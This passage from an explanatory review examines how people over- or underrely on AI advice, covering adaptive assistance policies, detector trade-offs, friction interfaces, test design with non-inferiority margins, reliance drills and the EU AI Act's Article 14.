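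The arguments for the AI's answer raise a similar problem. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write a convincing case for each option, regardless of which answer it would give, so a distrustful doctor could see a persuasive defence of a wrong diagnosis. The Llama test used a more honest method because it drew the arguments from the model's ten attempts at each question. It showed an argument against the model's answer only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer.

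### Learning which help to give

Designers can use data to learn which kind of help works best, instead of choosing trust cutoffs by hand. Noti and Chen, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues (2024), trained a model to show advice about reoffending only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right, which improved performance. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2025), Bhatt, Chen and colleagues developed a tool that learns a separate policy for each person as they work. Srinivasan and Thomason object that such a tool assumes people will keep responding to each kind of help in the same way, although experience with it may change their trust.

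In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used recorded decisions to learn policies for choosing what assistance to show. People chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For each question, the system could show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button to request both, or nothing.

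The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help largely at random. They then sorted the decisions into 64 situations according to the type of question, the person's need for cognition, two measures of her knowledge, and whether the AI was right. For each kind of help in each situation, the policy for accuracy kept a score and updated it after every recorded decision:

new score = old score + α × (result − old score)

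The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a small number that controls the size of each update. The policy picks the type of help with the highest score. The policy is essentially a table of average accuracies, each based on about 13 decisions.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants were significantly more accurate under this policy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first, people with a higher need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people with a lower need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

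These gains depended on information that a real system wouldn't have. The researchers told the policy whether the AI was right, as a deliberate simplification, and when the AI was wrong, the policy mostly hid its advice. For people with a lower need for cognition, it sometimes offered the request button instead. They pressed such buttons only 21% of the time in the earlier data, compared with 52% for the other group, so the button often had the same effect as showing nothing. (Few people pressed Lu and colleagues' button for a second opinion, either.)

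Hiding an AI's mistakes can also make it look better than it is. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition trusted the AI significantly more under the accuracy policy than when they always saw its advice. The second experiment didn't replicate this result. Misplaced trust would be dangerous if the system later failed to hide an error. Hiding some advice may also make people rely more on the advice they do see, as Swaroop and colleagues found in 2024 when people had no time pressure.

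Buçinca and colleagues also tried to teach people the task. People did better on later unaided questions with a policy designed for learning than with the accuracy policy, but only if they had a lower need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. In the second experiment, people in that group learned more when they always saw explanations without recommendations, but they also overrelied more. They may have thought about the explanations and found the misleading ones convincing.

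### Finding the people who overrely

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, identified overreliers by deliberately giving people wrong advice. They used the alien-medicine puzzles from the 2024 experiments. Two of these probe questions were enough to classify people as more or less prone to overreliance with 92% accuracy. (The rate they were predicting seems to have included the probes themselves, which would inflate that figure.)

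In a second experiment, with 526 people, overreliers got no advice when the AI was uncertain. The others always got advice, but had to answer before seeing it when the question was easy and the AI was certain. The researchers compared this with swapping the two groups' policies, always showing advice first, and choosing the help at random. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

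| | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Swapped | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Personalisation significantly helped the overreliers but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The other participants did slightly, but not significantly, worse with it than with any alternative. They were also significantly slower than with the swapped policy or with advice always first.

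The table also suggests that personalisation wasn't needed. Under the swapped policy, the other participants got the policy meant for overreliers. Giving everyone that policy would therefore have produced scores of +3 and +8, or about +6 overall, better than any of the four conditions. But the simulated AI was "uncertain" exactly when its advice was wrong, so this policy also depended on perfect error detection.

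The help people saw early in the session seems to have affected how they used the AI later. In the second half, the other participants followed 18% of completely wrong suggestions with random help, compared with 41% under the personalised policy. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a longer period of mixed help teaches people to check the AI. A system that adapts quickly could prevent them from learning this.

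Probes are also hard to use in real work. A doctor may recognise a fake patient, and wrong advice about a real one could cause harm. A designer could tell users that some cases will be tests without saying which, but they might then be more careful than usual.

### When the detector makes mistakes

Suppose the customs officer makes 1,000 decisions and 10% of the AI's codes are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong codes and 20% of the right ones:

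| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Right codes (900) | 180 | 720 |

The detector catches most of the errors and spares the officer 740 interruptions, but 69% of the remaining interruptions are for correct codes. For most of the flagged codes to be wrong, the detector would have to flag fewer than 9% of the correct codes while still catching 80% of the wrong ones.

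Hiding the flagged codes might not help either. If the officer would otherwise accept them all, she would get 180 of the 260 right, or 69%. Hiding them would improve her accuracy only if she were right more often than that without the AI. In the first exercise experiment, people with a higher need for cognition were right only 59% of the time on their own.

Suppose the officer would accept every code without friction, and that friction makes her reject half of the wrong codes and a tenth of the right ones. Adding friction to every parcel would prevent 50 errors and cause 90. Adding it only to the flagged parcels would prevent 40 and cause 18, a net gain of 22 correct decisions.

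That gain could disappear if she learns to distrust the AI. The system interrupts her on 26% of parcels, although the AI is wrong on only 10%. If she treats each interruption as a sign of a mistake, she will think the AI is wrong more than twice as often as it is. She may then distrust unflagged codes too. Collins and colleagues' extra click may have caused this kind of spillover. Rejecting 5% of the unflagged codes would catch one more error but lose 36 right answers, turning the gain of 22 into a loss of 13.

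If she finds out which flagged codes were right, she may instead learn to ignore the interruptions, since most were unnecessary. The designer could discourage both reactions by telling her that about three in ten flagged codes are wrong, compared with about three in a hundred of the rest.

These figures will change if the AI improves. If only 2% of its codes were wrong, the same detector would flag 16 wrong codes and 196 right ones. If the officer responded the same way, friction on the flagged codes would prevent 8 errors and cause about 20, even without any spillover.

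## Testing an interface for side effects

For example, a designer of insurance software might suspect that claims handlers accept an AI's recommendations to pay or refuse claims without reading the policy. She wants to make them select the clause that decides the claim before they can accept a recommendation. She needs to test whether this would improve their decisions or only make them reject more advice.

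The designer should start by writing down the bias she is targeting, here automation bias, and the side effect she expects. Underreliance is the most likely side effect, because a handler who picks the wrong clause may then reject a correct recommendation. Handlers might also pick any clause to unlock the button, or stop looking at the recommendations. Each possibility needs its own measure, chosen in advance so that she doesn't look for one that favours her design afterwards.

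### Setting up the groups and the advice

She assigns the handlers at random to three groups:

- The unaided group decides every claim without the AI.
- The control group uses the AI as it is now.
- The friction group has to pick a clause on repair claims, but not on theft claims.

The difference between the control and friction groups on repair claims is the effect of the clause question. Any difference on theft claims is spillover, which the extra click used by Collins and colleagues may have caused. Comparing the friction group with the unaided group shows whether the AI still helps once the friction is in place.

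The software should also choose at random whether a handler sees right or wrong advice on each claim. If the designer used the AI's own answers, the wrong advice would mostly appear on the hardest claims, and she couldn't tell whether handlers had missed the error or struggled with the claim. So she prepares a right and a wrong recommendation for every claim. The wrong ones should imitate mistakes the AI actually makes, since artificial errors can be easier to catch than real ones.

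Making half of the advice wrong would provide plenty of data on both kinds of error, but it could also change how handlers treat the AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and the average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. A test with many errors can still compare two interfaces, but it may underestimate how often handlers will accept advice at work.

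The participants should be real claims handlers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, and that about half of the 22 acknowledged this kind of limitation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with people recruited online. The tutors underrelied significantly more than the online group in three of the conditions with AI suggestions, including the one that showed only the AI's answer. A designer who tested those interfaces on the online group would have underestimated this side effect.

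### Measuring errors, time, workarounds and continued use

For each group that uses the AI, the designer records the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, which show whether discrimination (d′) or the acceptance threshold (c) has changed. Overall accuracy can stay about the same despite such a change. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on an AI more without much change in their accuracy, and much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

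Researchers have paid less attention to underreliance than to overreliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 studies reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. The actual gap may be smaller, because ten studies reported relative AI reliance, which falls when people reject advice that would have corrected them and so also reflects underreliance.

The designer should measure time from when the claim opens. In the study of persuasive explanations, timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared word by word. That is reasonable for timing the final decision, but it leaves out the time people spent reading while the text was appearing, which the company would have to pay for.

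The software's logs can show that a handler always picks the first clause within a second, but they won't record questions that handlers ask a different AI unless the test includes that AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a company's AI advice stays on the screen, but participants have to enter a code before a time limit to see advice from a "personal" AI. The researchers can therefore distinguish participants who didn't want the personal AI's advice from those who tried to get it and failed.

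The designer could also reverse the setup, adding the clause question to the company's AI and keeping an ordinary chatbot one click away. If handlers accept fewer wrong recommendations from the company's AI but get the same wrong answers from the chatbot, the clause question hasn't helped.

The bids in Anthis and colleagues' study are a useful measure of whether people will keep using a tool. Participants bid to use a tool that would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer then picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because people paid the random price rather than their own bid, they did best by bidding what they thought using the tool was worth. Ignoring effort and risk, a bid of 27 cents implies that the bidder expected the tool to succeed 54% of the time.

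Handlers who earn a bonus for correct decisions could bid in the same way to keep the AI for their next batch of claims. Unlike a low rating of the software, a low bid could reduce their bonus if the AI is useful. But handlers may also bid less because they have learned how often the AI is wrong, so the designer should compare the bids with how much the AI helps.

The test should last long enough for behaviour to change. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied an AI that sometimes declined to give advice. The abstentions affected experts' acceptance of advice only after the experts had experienced them. A designer who tested a similar feature on only the first few cases might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

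### Letting people say "I don't know"

A claims handler who isn't sure can ask a colleague, but many experiments require participants to answer every question. Those experiments can't show whether an AI makes people answer questions they should have left unanswered.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose ones that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Some participants could see the model's answers, and everyone could decline to respond.

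In the third study, some of the 843 participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Every question included a reminder of these stakes.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

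The incentive improved accuracy among people with the AI, but they still answered "I don't know" far less often than people without it. Without the unaided group for comparison, a researcher would have seen these responses quadruple, from 2% to 8%, and might have thought the problem largely solved. The table implies that people with the AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents.

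The experiments do not show that incentives helped people recognise wrong advice. Participants asked the AI for an average of 4.53 answers when money was at stake and 5.27 when it was not. Nearly all the answers were wrong, so people who used the AI less were likely to do better even if they could not tell good answers from bad ones. In the fourth study, which showed the AI's answers automatically, the incentive still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, but general distrust of the AI could explain that too. A designer can avoid this problem by including correct advice in the test.

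To interpret changes in how often people answer "I don't know", a tester also needs cases where the AI's advice is right. If a handler accepts a correct answer from the AI instead of passing the claim on, the AI has helped. A fall in "I don't know" responses is clearly harmful only when the advice is wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people to rate their confidence had encouraged them to guess. In the second study, people rated their confidence after every question, and only 17% of responses without AI or money at stake were "I don't know". The figure was 32% in the third study, which dropped the ratings, and 36% and 44% in the two earlier experiments. These were different samples, so the ratings may not be the cause, but the designer could check by asking only a random half of the handlers to rate their confidence.

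Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference in confidence between people with and without access to AI. Without money at stake, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 among people who could consult AI and 29.6 among those who could not, although the people with access to AI were much less accurate.

### Asking for a first answer is an intervention

Calculating the relative reliance rates requires participants to answer before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 studies asked for this initial answer, while four showed the advice immediately (some studies used both formats).

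Bo and colleagues chose the two-stage format to imitate someone who has already worked on a problem before consulting a chatbot. They warn that people who see the advice immediately have less reason to engage with the task, which can make overreliance artificially high. That is a good reason to ask for a first answer if users do work on the problem first.

The claims handlers see the recommendation as soon as they open a claim, so asking them to answer before seeing it would change the task. It might also make them less willing to accept any advice, as it seems to have done with the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. If every handler in the test answers first, even the control group will have a forcing function that the real product lacks. The clause question might then seem to have no effect because the handlers have already read the policy.

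The designer can't correct for the effect of answering first by subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect may depend on the rest of the interface. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested contrastive explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the participant's own. Earlier studies had found that people overrelied less when ordinary explanations came after their first decision, but contrastive explanations did not show this benefit. The researchers suggest that explanations addressed to a person's own answer were persuasive enough to cancel the benefit.

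A better solution is to also randomise whether participants answer before seeing the advice. Half of the control group and half of the friction group do so, and the rest see the advice immediately, as they would at work. If the clause question has a different effect in the two halves, the designer should use the result from the half that matches the product.

She can still estimate how many mistakes right advice corrected in that half, because the unaided group shows how people do on the same claims alone:

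share of mistakes corrected = (h − u) / (1 − u)

Here u is accuracy without the AI and h is accuracy with right advice. The formula assumes that right advice never makes anyone abandon a right answer. If unaided handlers are right on 60% of claims, and right advice raises this to 90% in the control group and 84% in the friction group, it has corrected 75% of mistakes in the control group and 60% in the friction group. This estimate works only for groups, since nobody knows which individual answers the advice changed.

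### The accuracy at which friction stops paying

The condition under which friction helps the customs officer was based on weighting all errors equally, but one of a claims handler's two kinds of error may be more serious than the other.

Let G be the gain in accuracy on claims with wrong advice, L the loss on claims with right advice, and a the share of claims on which the AI is right. If Cw is the cost of accepting wrong advice and Cr the cost of rejecting right advice, friction pays when:

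(1 − a) × G × Cw > a × L × Cr

Adding a × G × Cw to both sides gives G × Cw > a × (G × Cw + L × Cr). Friction therefore pays only when the AI's accuracy is below:

a* = G × Cw / (G × Cw + L × Cr)

The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives estimates of 0.19 for G and 0.05 for L. With these values, the break-even accuracy is:

| Cost of the errors | Break-even accuracy (a*) |
|---|---|
| Rejecting right advice costs five times as much | 0.43 |
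| Equal | 0.79 |
| Accepting wrong advice costs twice as much | 0.88 |
| Accepting wrong advice costs five times as much | 0.95 |

If the AI is right 95% of the time, this friction prevents about one error per hundred decisions and causes nearly five, so it does more harm than good if the errors are equally serious. Its benefit would equal its harm if accepting wrong advice were five times as serious as rejecting right advice.

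The result is sensitive to L, which has a standard error of very roughly four points. At equal costs, the break-even accuracy would be 0.95 if the true value of L were one point and 0.68 if it were nine. The experiment therefore can't settle whether the friction would help with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

Time lowers the break-even point further. If each use of the friction costs T, then:

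a* = (G × Cw − T) / (G × Cw + L × Cr)

When the two errors cost the same and the delay costs one-fiftieth as much as either, a* falls from 0.79 to 0.71. The company pays for this delay on every claim, however rarely the AI is wrong.

The designer should repeat the test when the company replaces its AI model. A better model raises a, but it can also change G and L. If the new model's remaining mistakes are subtle, handlers may read the right clause and still miss them, which reduces G and therefore the break-even accuracy.

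### Why "no significant increase" proves little

In a small hypothetical test, each group makes 100 decisions where the AI's advice is correct. The control group accepts the advice 70 times and the friction group accepts it 68 times. The difference is far from statistically significant, so the designer might report that the clause question does not increase underreliance.

The data don't support that. The difference has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 13-point loss to a 9-point gain. If the clause question lowered acceptance by 5 points, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in eight.

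Similarly, in the abstention study, experts whose AI could abstain accepted advice 3.9 points more often than those in the control group before they had experienced any abstentions (p = .784). The paper cites this as one of three reasons to think its instructions to participants did not cause the later effect. But the p-value implies a standard error of about 14 points, so the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from −24 to +32 points, which makes the null result weak evidence against an effect of the instructions.

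A non-inferiority test is a better way to check for side effects. Before collecting data, the designer chooses a margin, the largest loss she would accept. She assumes that the clause question causes a loss at least that large unless the data rule it out. With a one-sided 5% test, the clause question passes only if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the loss is below the margin.

The number of decisions on right advice that she needs in each group is roughly:

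n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

Here p is the acceptance rate and M is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing if there is no true loss. For an acceptance rate of 70% and a margin of five points, n is about 1,040. If the true loss is one point, which is well within the margin, the chance of passing drops to about 63%.

The figure of 1,040 decisions assumes that they are independent. Decisions by the same person usually aren't, because some handlers accept nearly everything and others are suspicious. If m is the number of decisions per handler and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 decisions per handler and a correlation of 0.1, the designer needs about 3,000 decisions on right advice from 150 handlers in each group.

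Cohen and colleagues handled both issues well in an analysis of 206 decisions by 27 people. Their model accounted for repeated decisions by the same person, and they tested whether the link between initial confidence and reliance differed across two kinds of support. The odds ratio was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.59. They reported that they had found no evidence of a difference and did not claim that there was none.

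Even with a fixed margin, similar differences near the cutoff can get opposite results. Anthis and colleagues set a margin of five cents in advance for two comparisons of bids. One comparison passed (p = .016) and the other narrowly failed (p = .050), although both differences were about two cents, judging by the test statistics. (The paper prints one of them as minus two cents, which doesn't fit its test statistic.) The designer should therefore report the interval as well as whether the interface passed.

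She can use the break-even formula to choose the margin. Solved for L, it gives the largest loss that the friction can cause and still pay:

L = G × Cw × (1 − a) / (a × Cr)

If G is 0.19, both kinds of error are equally harmful and the AI is right 90% of the time, the margin is only 2.1 points. A five-point margin would allow an interface that did more harm than good to pass the test. Ruling out a 2.1-point loss takes about 5,800 independent decisions per group, more than most companies could collect before release. The designer may have to accept more uncertainty, or give the new interface to a random half of the offices and keep measuring.

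### Reliance drills after release

Once handlers use the interface for real claims, the designer no longer controls which advice is wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes deliberately adding some errors to the advice. The researchers compare these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

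An organisation first decides what kind of error to add and assesses the risk, then runs the drill, checks for harm and helps people who missed the error. In the paper's main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the system adds a small but important medical mistake. If the doctor tries to send that email, the system blocks it and shows her the mistake. Doctors can suspend the drills when an email is urgent. For some work, such as commanding nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

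Drills this rare provide little evidence about individual people. A doctor who handles 30 drafts on each of 230 working days would face about seven drills a year. Even if she caught 90% of errors, she would have about a 50% chance of missing at least one of the seven. Hunter and colleagues would flag her as *potentially* over-reliant after one miss and start with a simple warning, which seems to be about as much as the evidence supports.

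Missing an AI's mistake doesn't prove overreliance, because under one definition people are over-reliant only when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A doctor who misses a mistake about the dose of a rare drug may not have known the right dose. An organisation testing an interface needs results from unaided doctors to know which errors doctors should be able to catch.

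Drills also measure only overreliance, so a doctor who distrusts the AI and rewrites every draft will pass them all. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could cause underreliance, make staff anxious or push them towards AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend debriefing staff after each drill to explain that they should neither ignore the AI nor trust it blindly.

The paper also outlines a trial but gives no results. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. If the students who had drills did worse overall than those who had AI without drills, this could be a sign of underreliance, but comparing how often the two groups accept correct advice would test this more directly.

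The trial would also be small for that purpose. If each student saw correct advice on 60 questions, and decisions by the same student had a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 decisions in each group would provide about as much information as 435 independent decisions. At a 70% acceptance rate, the trial could reliably rule out a loss of about eight percentage points, but not one of five.

Drills would be more useful to the insurance company for comparing interfaces than for judging handlers. If half of its offices have the clause question, the company can run the same drills in every office and compare how many errors handlers catch with and without the question. It should also review a random sample of ordinary claims on which the AI was right and count how often handlers rejected its advice.

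### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

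Article 14 has no matching provision about rejecting good output. Its general aim of minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights could cover underreliance, since a doctor who overrides a correct warning may harm a patient. It also says overseers should understand a system's capacities as well as its limitations. But overreliance is the only reliance error it names, so a provider working through its list could easily test for that error alone.

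In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. As far as they know, Article 14 is also the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They criticise the article for requiring only awareness of the bias and for placing that duty on providers, when part of the problem arises in the organisations that use the systems. For example, a hospital can cause automation bias by giving its staff too little time to check an AI's output, whatever the provider tells them.

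Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would need to know the right decision, and often nobody does. A pre-release test with prepared answers avoids this problem, though it can't prove what happened in a later case. They recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

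Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
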